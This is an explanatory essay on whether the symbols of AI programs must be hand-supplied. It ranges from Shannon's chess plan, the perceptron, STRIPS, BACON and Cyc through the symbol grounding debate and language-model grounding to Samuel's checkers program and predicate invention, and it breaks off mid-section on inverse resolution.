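# Symbolic AI and learned representations: must a program's symbols be supplied in advance?

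## What it means for symbols to be supplied in advance

In symbolic artificial intelligence, a program manipulates symbols, such as codes for chess pieces or the terms of a logical formula, by explicit rules. A person chose the symbols of a classic symbolic program before it ran. A machine learning program adjusts itself to data and in doing so works out some of its own internal encoding. Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the mid-1950s until the mid-1990s, but most of today's well-known systems come from machine learning. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disputed whether a person must always supply a program's basic symbols or whether the program could arrive at them by itself. The dispute has come up again in the study of cause and effect, where the standard mathematical models start from variables that a person has already picked out.

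Both approaches go back to the 1950s, and *Psychological Review* published an early statement of each in its 1958 volume. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed to explain human problem solving with programs made up of primitive information processes and exact rules for combining them. Newell and Simon had already specified such a program in *The Logic Theory Machine*. It finds proofs of theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb instead of a systematic algorithm.

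Later that year Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a hypothetical machine that learns to tell stimuli apart. A grid of light-sensitive points connects at random to a layer of association units, each of which fires if the excitation it receives, minus the inhibition, reaches a threshold. The association units feed a set of response units, which suppress one another until one response dominates. The connections stay fixed, and learning changes only each association unit's "value", a number that determines how much its signal counts. In the simplest version, a unit gains a little value whenever it is active. Similar stimuli tend to excite the same units, so after enough exposures they tend to produce the same response. Rosenblatt wrote the theory in terms of probability "rather than symbolic logic" because he thought logic was poorly suited to a network whose precise structure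 is unknown.

The machine built on this plan, the Mark I Perceptron, had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes footage from the mid-1960s in which a researcher projects slides of faces and works two switches, one labelled "man / woman" and the other "wrong / right". The machine classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair, and the researcher marks the answer wrong. The researcher decided that there would be two answers and what each meant, but he never told the machine what a face or hair is.

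## Symbols, representations and features

A *symbol* is a discrete, reusable item that can combine with others into expressions and can stand for something. For example, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, encoded each square of the board as one of thirteen whole numbers from −6 to 6: 0 for an empty square, 1 for a white pawn, 2 for a white knight, 3 for a white bishop, and so on up to 6 for the white king, with minus signs for the black pieces. A row of 64 of these numbers, plus one more to show whose turn it is, forms an expression that describes a position (leaving aside castling and one or two other details).

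Newell and Simon (1976), who held that systems of symbols have the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action, defined designation without reference to anybody's intentions in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. When Shannon's program is playing White and comes to a 3, the code for a bishop, it starts the subroutine that lists bishop moves, so its behaviour depends on the code. It is less clear whether its behaviour depends on the wooden bishop on the table, since a person has to enter the opponent's moves and carry out the machine's.

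A *supplied symbol* is one that the designer fixes before the program runs or learns. The *vocabulary* is the full set of symbols or variables available to the program, and a *primitive* is a symbol that is not defined in terms of others in the same system. Shannon's thirteen codes are primitives, but "doubled pawn" is not, because a program can define it from the codes as two pawns of one colour on the same file.

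*Representation* is a broader word for the internal form in which a system encodes its input, whether or not that form consists of symbols. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents the pieces in a position as twelve 8 × 8 grids of zeros and ones, one for each type of piece on each side (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). This is Shannon's information in a different layout. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, computes a "hidden state", a large array of numbers, from whatever it observes. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), placed no constraint on what those numbers mean. They need not match the true state of the board or even allow anyone to reconstruct it. The hidden state is still a representation, even though it may contain nothing that corresponds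 to a bishop.

A *feature* is a measurable property of the input that a system uses. People can design features by hand, as Shannon did for judging how good a position is for White. His formula compares the two sides feature by feature, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, (a_i - b_i)$$

Here aᵢ is White's count of feature i, bᵢ is Black's, and wᵢ is the weight. A king has a weight of 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 from its owner's total, and each legal move available adds 0.1. If White is a knight ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and ten more legal moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses. Nearly seven decades later, the strongest conventional chess programs still worked this way,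 with longer lists of handcrafted features and better-tuned weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them, the 2016 version of Stockfish. AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a handcrafted list, and training determines which properties of a position the network responds to.

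In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Rosenblatt considered how a perceptron might distinguish 100 classes of stimulus. It could have 100 separate responses, one per class, or it could have seven yes-or-no responses for characteristics such as dark or light, tall or short, and straight or curved, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In the second scheme, all seven units together identify each class. Rosenblatt pointed out that the saving disappears if the stimuli have no such separable characteristics, because the machine then needs a unit for "dog or not dog". Each of the seven units still stands for a characteristic we can name, but distributed representations are often harder to interpret. In the perceptron's association layer, where the wiring is random, any one learned association may draw on a large proportion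 of the units, so removing some units slightly weakens every association but erases none.

A learned response is not necessarily a symbol in the full sense, because it may not combine with others into expressions. Rosenblatt described roughly this limit in the perceptron. It could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right, but it generally could not follow an instruction that depends on a relation between two things, such as "Name the object left of the square".

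## Four things a designer can supply

Supplying a program's symbols can mean providing at least four different things: the vocabulary, its *grounding* (whatever connects a symbol inside the system to the thing it stands for), the rules for operating on the symbols, and the means, if the program has any, of building new ones. A designer may provide some of these without the others.

Shannon provided the vocabulary and all the rules. His plan has a subprogram for making a move, six that list possible moves (one for each type of piece), one that collects all the legal moves, one for the evaluation, and a master program that compares the outcomes. The bishop subprogram steps outward along a diagonal, listing each empty square. It stops at the first piece it meets, and lists that square too if the piece is an enemy. It then repeats this for the other three diagonals. The plan has no way to build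 new symbols, and Shannon said its chief weakness was that the machine "will not learn by mistakes". He considered a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights of the evaluation based on the results of past games, but thought the available methods impractical. The symbols' only grounding was the person at the keyboard. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person still had to sit across from him to recognise and move the pieces, because the computer could do neither. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, describe the scene as an inversion of the mechanical Turk, the supposed chess automaton with a man hidden inside.

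The designers of AlphaZero, which lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, supplied the pieces and the rules of the game and left the judgement of positions to learning. Silver and colleagues call this learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no knowledge of the domain except the rules. The term fairly describes how AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions, but it fits the network's input less well. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that the network's input and output layers are hand-crafted and differ from game to game. For example, the chess input includes a grid for bishops because the designers knew that chess has bishops. However, Silver and colleagues based the encoding only on the basic rules, and it is hard to see how anyone could supply the rules of chess without also supplying the pieces.

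MuZero is not given the rules of the game. It learns one function that turns an observation into a hidden state, another that predicts the next hidden state and the reward from the current state and a candidate action, and a third that predicts a promising move and the expected outcome from a hidden state. It is trained only to predict the reward, the move and the outcome accurately. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which had the rules, in chess and shogi, and did slightly better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran it on 57 Atari video games, where the input was the screen and nobody had listed the objects on it. The designers still supplied a set of possible actions and a score to maximise.

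Schölkopf and von Kügelgen contrast chess with spoken language. A chess program clearly operates on positions and pieces, but a recording of speech is a long series of air-pressure measurements, and its basic symbols are not obvious. They might be individual sounds, syllables or words, and nothing in the signal reliably marks where one ends and another begins. A designer can settle part of the matter by choosing the letters of the alphabet as the output and training a network on recordings paired with transcripts. The vocabulary is then as much a human choice as Shannon's codes. But the network has to learn the grounding, the link between sounds and letters, which nobody had managed to write down well. Any units it uses between the sound and the letters are also learned rather than supplied.

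Sometimes even the categories can come from the data. Rosenblatt reported this for a perceptron whose association units have values that decay at a rate proportional to their size. When shown a random series of stimuli from two dissimilar classes, the perceptron comes to give a different response to each class, even if every response is reinforced, right or wrong. Simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed this. The experimenter had still provided a response with exactly two settings, and what counted as "dissimilar" depended partly on how the machine was built.

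Vocabulary and rules are harder to separate than this suggests. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use the name "symbol-rule hypothesis" for the early hope that symbols processed by human-designed rules would be enough for intelligence, but they caution that the name suggests a separation between representations and computations that is hard to uphold in practice. In Shannon's program, for example, 3 is the code for a bishop largely because the program moves a 3 diagonally. If the designer swapped the bishop and rook subprograms, along with the starting squares and the weights 3 and 5, then 3 would be the rook, even though the list of codes would be unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's paper gives a more technical example from kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms built around a function (the kernel) that compares two data points. The choice of kernel determines both how the data are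 represented and which functions the algorithm can learn. So it is safer to ask about a system's vocabulary and its rules without assuming that they are separate parts of the system.

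## What statistical and causal models take as given

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen sort four approaches by what people have to provide at the outset.

| Approach | Symbols or variables | What relates them |
|---|---|---|
| Classic AI | Supplied | Rules, supplied |
| Machine learning | Learned, as representations | Statistical patterns, learned |
| Causal modelling | Supplied | Cause and effect, supplied or inferred from data |
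| Causal representation learning | To be learned | Cause and effect, to be learned |

As the chess programs suggested, the machine-learning row is true of the layers inside a network but much less true of its inputs and outputs. In the standard problem of statistical learning theory, as the same paper describes it, the learner receives inputs labelled +1 or −1 and has to find a function that predicts the label. A person chose those two classes, just as a person labelled the switch "man / woman".

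The other limit is that a statistical model captures which things go together as long as conditions stay the same, which is not enough to predict what happens when someone intervenes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that seeing people with open umbrellas suggests it is raining, but closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain. Likewise, the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

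A *structural causal model* is a way of writing down the missing information. It consists of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here PAᵢ (for "parents") is the set of variables that directly cause Xᵢ, Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it, and fᵢ is the function that combines them. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. For example, let X := U_X and Y := 3X + U_Y, where the noise terms U_X and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, replacing the function that normally determines it. Setting X to 1, written do(X := 1), gives Y a normal distribution with mean 3. Setting Y to 5 replaces the equation for Y and does not affect X, whose mean stays at 0. By contrast, *observing* that Y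 is 5 raises the expected value of X to 1.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X. The model can also be used to work out what would have happened in a particular case. If X was 2 and Y was 6.5, then the noise in Y must have been 0.5, so if X had been 1, Y would have been 3.5.

All of this assumes that X and Y have already been chosen. The equation begins with a list of variables, which play the same part in causal modelling as the thirteen codes do in Shannon's program. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality assumes the variables are given, whereas raw data such as images do not come divided into variables. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the variables in such data. Some methods infer from data which of the listed variables cause which, but Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a good deal of prior knowledge has already gone into deciding what to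 measure before such a method starts.

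## Programs whose symbols were specified by hand

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon made their boldest case for symbols in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* was that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system (necessity), and that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency). They regarded this as an empirical claim, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and knew of no way to prove it by logic alone. Their evidence was twenty years of working programs, the success of similar programs as models of human problem solving, and the lack of any equally precise rival in psychology.

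Besides symbols and expressions, a physical symbol system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it gives the system access to that object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. In LISP, the programming language that Newell and Simon thought closest to their definition, the expression (PLUS 2 3) is a list of three symbols, which a program can take apart or edit like any other list. The machine can also run this list as an instruction, and the result is 5.

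Newell and Simon also required that the system have expressions for every process it can perform, and that it be able to create any expression and alter it in any way. Expressions must last until something changes them, and the system must have room for practically any number of them. Finally, a symbol may designate any expression: "it is not prescribed a priori what expressions it can designate." For example, a LISP program can create a new symbol while running and use it to stand for a list it has just built.

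So the hypothesis does not require a programmer to choose the symbols, and a system that invented all of its own would satisfy the definition equally well. But this last condition only allows symbols to name expressions, which are inside the machine. It does not explain how a symbol could come to designate something outside it, such as a horse. Newell and Simon took their model of designation from list processing, a technique of the mid-1950s in which a list can hold the addresses of other lists. They recalled that colleagues kept asking which list ultimately held the data, when the lists held only symbols that designated other structures of symbols.

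They also acknowledged that a program needed a lot before it could start. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. The generator needs a *problem space*, a set of symbol structures that can represent the possible situations. They said it was still an open research question how a system could construct a suitable problem space for itself.

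Newell and Simon's example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The problem is whether 31 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that represents only squares and tiles could try every arrangement. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every tile covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work. The puzzle can be stated without mentioning colour, so a program given only the terms of that statement would have to introduce colour itself. Newell and Simon called the discovery of such representations "largely unexplored territory", and in the meantime programmers supplied them.

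### A planning operator for the blocks world

The "blocks world", a simulated table with a few toy blocks on it, was a favourite test for early AI programs. Around 1970 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute, developed a planning program called STRIPS that described each action with three lists: what must be true beforehand, what stops being true, and what becomes true. In this style, an operator for moving block x from y to z might look like this:

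| Part of Move(x, y, z) | Statements |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | On(x, y), Clear(x), Clear(z) |
| Deletions | On(x, y), Clear(z) |
| Additions | On(x, z), Clear(y) |

A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that B and C are clear. The goal is On(A, C). The planner cannot move A yet, because Clear(A) is not among the true statements, so it searches for an action that would add it. One such action is Move(C, A, B), whose preconditions hold. It deletes On(C, A) and Clear(B) and adds On(C, B) and Clear(A). The planner can then apply Move(A, Table, C), which produces a tower with B at the bottom, C in the middle and A on top.

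The planner worked out the order of the two moves. The programmer supplied everything else: the relations On and Clear, the names of the blocks, the operator, the starting state, the goal and the search method. The programmer also had to know a fair amount about blocks to correct the operator. As written, it permits Move(C, A, C), which puts C on top of itself, because all the preconditions are true. The programmer has to add that x and z must differ. When z is the table, the operator deletes Clear(Table), and the planner then treats the table as full after one block. The usual remedy is a separate operator for moving things to the table. Some later researchers have tried to derive planning symbols from the actions a robot can take.

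The programmer also supplies knowledge by leaving things out of the lists. STRIPS keeps every fact unchanged unless an operator's lists change it, so the programmer does not have to write that moving C leaves B where it was. This saves a great deal of writing, but it is safe only if the programmer has listed every change the operator makes.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon also worked on BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s to model how scientists find laws in data. One of its best-known results was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The first version, BACON.1, received three rows of numbers for imaginary planets, which its authors acknowledged they had "contrived" to fit the law exactly. The program used a few simple rules: if two quantities rose together, it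 considered their ratio; if one rose as the other fell, it considered their product; and if a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, which states that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

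BACON.3 did much the same with real planets. Instead of the period, it used a slope s, the rate at which a planet's angle changes over time, calculated from a lower-level table of angles. For Mercury, the distance D is 0.387 (taking the Earth's distance as 1) and s is 4.091. For Jupiter, they are 5.199 and 0.083. In both cases D³s² is about 0.97, and the program tolerated small discrepancies. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) also reports versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law, the ideal gas law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and constant acceleration.

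BACON defined new terms, such as D³/P², but it built each one from the columns of data it was given. Before the search began, somebody had decided that distance and time mattered, that brightness and colour did not, and that distance should be measured from the Sun rather than the Earth. BACON.3 could not add a missing variable, although according to Langley it could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it.

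The remaining search was not trivial, even for people. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received equivalent planetary data without being told what the numbers measured. Four of them found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, and their methods resembled BACON's. This is good evidence that BACON models reasonably well the part of discovery that starts with a two-column table.

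BACON's developers also wanted to explain the historical discoveries, and the choice of inputs matters more for that purpose. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* examines their other case involving Kepler, the sine law of refraction, which says how far light bends when it passes between media. BACON.4 found that the ratio of two sines is constant for a given pair of media, but its developers had told it to look at sines. BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, and the ratio of those lengths is the sine.

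The main refraction data for many centuries came from the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, and Kepler used a slightly altered copy. Heeffer found that a quadratic formula fits Ptolemy's figures perfectly. If light strikes water at an angle of i degrees and n = i/10, the angle in the water is

$$r = \frac{33n - n^2}{4}$$

At 80 degrees this gives 50, exactly the figure in Ptolemy's table, whereas the sine law gives about 48. A program that induced a law from the historical data would therefore have found the wrong one. Heeffer's explanation is that the table was not raw observation. Its increments shrink by half a degree each time, a standard arithmetical device in ancient astronomy.

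### Suggestive names and ready-made representations

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an essay mocking his own field. One of his targets was "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood anything. He thought that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver would have attracted less excitement as the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

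We can easily apply McDermott's test to the blocks world by renaming On, Clear and Move as G1, G2 and G3. The planner finds the same plan, so the English words were helping only the reader. But the renamed lists still change in step with what real blocks would do, which is enough to meet Newell and Simon's definition, provided that something connects the lists to the blocks. The test is better at exposing inflated claims about a program than at showing that its symbols designate nothing.

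A deeper criticism concerns the work people do before a program starts. *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) argued that traditional AI had started from hand-coded representations and so had largely ignored "high-level perception", the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. Its main examples included BACON and SME, a program that finds analogies between two situations, each supplied as a list of logical statements. The paper argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, because how we represent a situation depends on what we are doing with it. It therefore rejected the defense that these programs model the later stages of thought and that somebody else can build a "representation module" to supply the inputs.

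Their alternative was Copycat, which solves letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, how should mrrjjj change?" Copycat starts from a sparse description of the strings and builds up the rest by rules, and how it represents one string depends on the others. In this puzzle, comparing mrrjjj with abc can lead Copycat to represent mrrjjj as groups of lengths 1, 2 and 3, which suggests the answer mrrjjjj. Without the comparison, there would be little reason to include the lengths. Copycat's designers still supplied the alphabet and concepts such as "successor" and "group".

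SME's designers, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, replied six years later in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They agreed that building representations interacts with using them, but denied that this makes the two processes inseparable; a system can alternate between them, they argued, and each is still worth studying by itself. They also disputed the charge that SME received only the relevant facts. Its inputs usually included irrelevant information and misleading possible matches, and SME had to choose the best interpretation from a much larger set. Some inputs were very large compared with Copycat's, and in several projects the inputs came from other programs.

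PHINEAS, one of those projects, used SME to learn physical theories. In one run it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its memory for something that behaved similarly and found a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched the two situations, pairing temperature with pressure, and PHINEAS proposed a new process, PROCESS-1, that relates temperatures as liquid flow relates pressures. PHINEAS then had to fill in the details, since it was not obvious what should correspond to the liquid or its path.

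The example rebuts the claim that building and using representations cannot be modelled as separate, cooperating processes, but it is weaker against the complaint about hand-coding. PHINEAS was given "temperature" as a ready-made quantity, and it searched for an explanation in physical theories that people had written. Other programs assembled the inputs to SME, but from a vocabulary that people had devised.

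### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

In principle, programmers could keep supplying whatever knowledge a program turned out to lack, though the amount could be large. Newell and Simon estimated that a program might need to store around 50,000 patterns to play master-level chess, even though chess is a small domain with fixed rules. They also noted that each major new system had taken substantial effort to build.

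Cyc was the most determined attempt to write common sense into a program by hand. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team wrote everyday knowledge in a logical language, including facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people stay dead after they die and that a glass must be upright to hold water. Lenat hoped that once the system had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. Over several decades, the team put in more than a thousand person-years and wrote millions of statements. They were still writing them by hand long after Lenat had expected reading to take over.

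Everyday knowledge is difficult to specify by hand partly because statements have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins do not, and neither does a bird with a broken wing, unless it is in an aeroplane. Some statements are true only in a context. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the novel, but vampires do not exist. Cyc's developers therefore divided its knowledge into "microtheories", which must be consistent internally but not with one another. Somebody must decide where each addition belongs and how it interacts with what is already there.

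Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thought that hand-specified symbols had a more basic problem than the amount of work they required. He described a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly until it turns out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers can add a rule about telephones, but Harnad doubted that they could anticipate all such cases, because nothing connects the program's symbols to actual telephones.

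### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbol system manipulates its tokens by rules that respond only to their shapes.
2. People can consistently interpret the tokens as standing for things, but the rules make no use of the interpretation.
3. Defining a token in terms of other tokens only leads to more tokens.
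4. The meanings of our own thoughts do not depend on an outside interpreter.
5. Therefore thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols, and at least some of the symbols must connect to things in the world by some other route.

For the second step Harnad relied on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself answering written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes. His answers might look just like a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. For the third step Harnad asked us to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to other Chinese words, whose entries lead to more. Someone who already speaks another language might manage, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because they know a good deal about the world and what people write about it. Harnad thought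 someone with no first language could not do it. He added in a footnote that giving the learner all of Chinese literature would not help.

A supporter of the symbolic view could accept all this and say that the symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way", for example through cameras and motors. Harnad replied that picking out the right objects is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and that people who talk of plugging in a camera treat it as a detail. He considered grounding a problem for theories of the mind but not for AI in general, because an automated dictionary can be useful even if its entries have no intrinsic meaning.

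Harnad proposed to build meaning from the bottom up, using two kinds of representation that are not symbols. *Iconic* representations are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. We can judge how alike two things are by comparing their icons. But icons blend into one another, so we cannot use them to tell whether something is a horse or a mule. For that we need *categorical* representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things we might confuse them with. Some of these may be innate, but Harnad thought we learn most of them. A neural network could learn them by adjusting its connections after feedback about the correct name.

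An elementary symbol is the name of one of these categories. Other symbols can be defined by combining elementary ones, and they inherit their grounding from them. For example, a system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes can define "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes", and could in principle recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

In this proposal, the system learns how its symbols are grounded and can combine them to define new ones, but in Harnad's example a teacher still provides the elementary names and decides when they apply. The proposal also depends on being able to define the rest of our vocabulary from names for things we can sense, which is much less obviously possible for "because" or "debt" than for "zebra".

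### Whether a language model's vectors are grounded

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a rough test of Harnad's footnote. They learn from enormous amounts of text and compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols that a programmer has defined. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) found their abilities surprising and suggested that language may have helpful regularities that emerge at such a scale. He still held that ChatGPT lacks the direct connection to the senses that would link its words to the things they refer to.

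*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrated the worry with a thought experiment adapted from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts it and starts replying to both castaways. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the people reading them. Bender and Koller expected that the octopus would eventually be found out, for instance when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière took language models' plausible answers to such questions as evidence against this, so in their version the castaways may never notice.

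They then argued that the intuition is wrong. They distinguished five things that people call grounding, including links between words and sensory representations, links among words, and the common ground between speakers. In their view, the only one essential to Harnad's problem is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. They objected that Harnad's own solution ties one representation to another but doesn't explain how the sensory one connects to the world. This is a little unfair, because Harnad did explain that connection by a causal link from objects to the senses and a history of interacting with those objects.

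Their own account is similar but does not require senses. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about it and if a process of selection, such as evolution or training, has preserved the state *because* it carries that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, since people who see and handle things wrote the text. Most of us know about quarks just as indirectly. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière said that their most straightforward argument for the second condition comes from fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model more helpful and accurate. If this training preserves an internal state because it leads to true answers, its success depends on how the world is. They argued more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game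 can develop internal states that track the position on the board and affect which moves it predicts.

Several philosophers deny that a model's words refer to things just because the model has indirect information about them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. People have already connected the words in the training text to the world, and the model relies on those connections without making its own. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and the reader connects "Paris" to the city. Floridi and colleagues extend this to models trained on images, because an image file is also a representation made by people. But if a camera's pixels are only representations, it is hard to see why the signals from a retina are not. They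 answer that human perception is a continuous, bodily experience of the world, which shifts the argument from reference to experience.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but objects to the condition about selection. The theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow gained its credibility from animals, which evolution selects for feeding themselves and escaping from predators. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language, and the model's link to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. This objection is strong where raters reward whatever sounds right, weaker where they check the facts, and weaker still where the result doesn't depend on raters, as when a program written by the model either runs or crashes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post also points to newer robot-control models,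 such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, the state of the robot's body and its actions. At least some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot achieve a particular result.

Others accept that a model's reference is borrowed but deny that this makes it worthless. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, draws on work by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argued that the words in a model's training data already have a history of referring to things. A schoolchild can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because other people have passed the name down. Rhee thinks this leaves out how a model uses the reference it inherits. On Rhee's account, referring to Paris means having a pattern of abilities, such as telling the French city from the one in Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the topic. Training turns traces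 of these patterns in human writing into numerical relations inside the model. The result is at most a derivative kind of reference, without perception or understanding. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a connection that passes through other people counts as the system's own, and experiments on the models may not settle it. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a possibility in their post that is easier to investigate. If a model's internal states do represent things, they need not match human concepts, even though people wrote the training data. The model may track features of the world that are useful for prediction but that we have no words for.

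## Symbolic programs that define new symbols

### Samuel's list of terms

A program can also start with symbols that a person supplied and define new ones itself. Arthur Samuel of IBM encountered the main difficulty with this idea while writing one of the first programs that learned from experience. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after eight or ten hours of play a computer could learn to play better than its programmer.

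Like Shannon's chess plan, the program scored a position by adding up weighted terms, but it adjusted the weights itself. It compared a position's initial score with the score it reached later by looking ahead, and gave more weight to the terms that had correctly indicated whether the later score would be higher or lower. It also changed which terms it used. Samuel supplied a count of pieces, which the program could not alter, and 38 other terms, of which 16 were in use at any one time and 22 were in reserve. After each move, the program put a mark against the least useful active term. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. The program therefore replaced about one term every eight moves, and a rejected term stayed in reserve for about 176 moves.

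Samuel anticipated the objection that the program should generate its own terms, and replied that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised." Even when writing terms by hand, he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. He found a few useful terms more or less by accident, including one that measures how far the pieces spread out from a diagonal of the board. He had also tried several abstract ways of scoring positions that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none of them worked. In the end he included many overlapping terms and hoped that they covered everything that mattered.

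Only 27 of the terms were simple. The others were logical combinations of two simple terms, such as "A and B" or "A but not B". There are 351 ways to pair 27 terms and four combinations for each pair, which makes 1,404 possible combinations. Samuel used only a few. Each combination is a new symbol made from old ones, and a program can combine the combinations too. Generating new symbols is therefore easy, but deciding which to keep is hard.

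### Programs that reuse what they have learned

In the 1960s Ranan Banerji argued that a learning program needs a description language that can grow. In *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Sammut traces several later programs to this idea. One of them, Brian Cohen's CONFUCIUS, learned a concept by listing everything that was true of an example and then removing statements that proved unnecessary. It could use each concept to learn the next. Once it had learned that two points are "connected" if each is a neighbour of the other, it could describe a triangle as three points, each connected to the other two. A trainer still decided which concepts to teach and in what order.

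Sammut's own program, Marvin, tested a guess by constructing an example and asking the trainer whether it belonged to the concept. A single example was enough to expose a wrong guess, as long as Marvin already had every predicate it needed in memory. (A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation, such as On in the blocks world.) Sammut acknowledges that Marvin could not work without this assumption, and that being able to invent predicates would have helped.

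In *predicate invention*, a learning program introduces a relation that was not in the vocabulary it was given. Stephen Muggleton's program Duce did a simple version of this in 1987, for statements without variables. Duce introduced a new symbol only if this made its set of rules smaller. Muggleton and Wray Buntine extended the method to relations with their program Cigol, described in *Machine Invention of First-Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (1988).

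### Inventing "parent"

*Resolution* is a standard rule for automated deduction. Suppose a program contains the rules that X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of Y and Y is a parent of Z, and that fathers are parents. Resolution combines them to conclude that X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of Y and Y is the father of Z. *Inverse resolution* starts from conclusions like this one and works back to statements that would imply them. Many different statements could imply the same conclusions, so the result is a guess, whereas the result of a deduction is certain if its premises are true.

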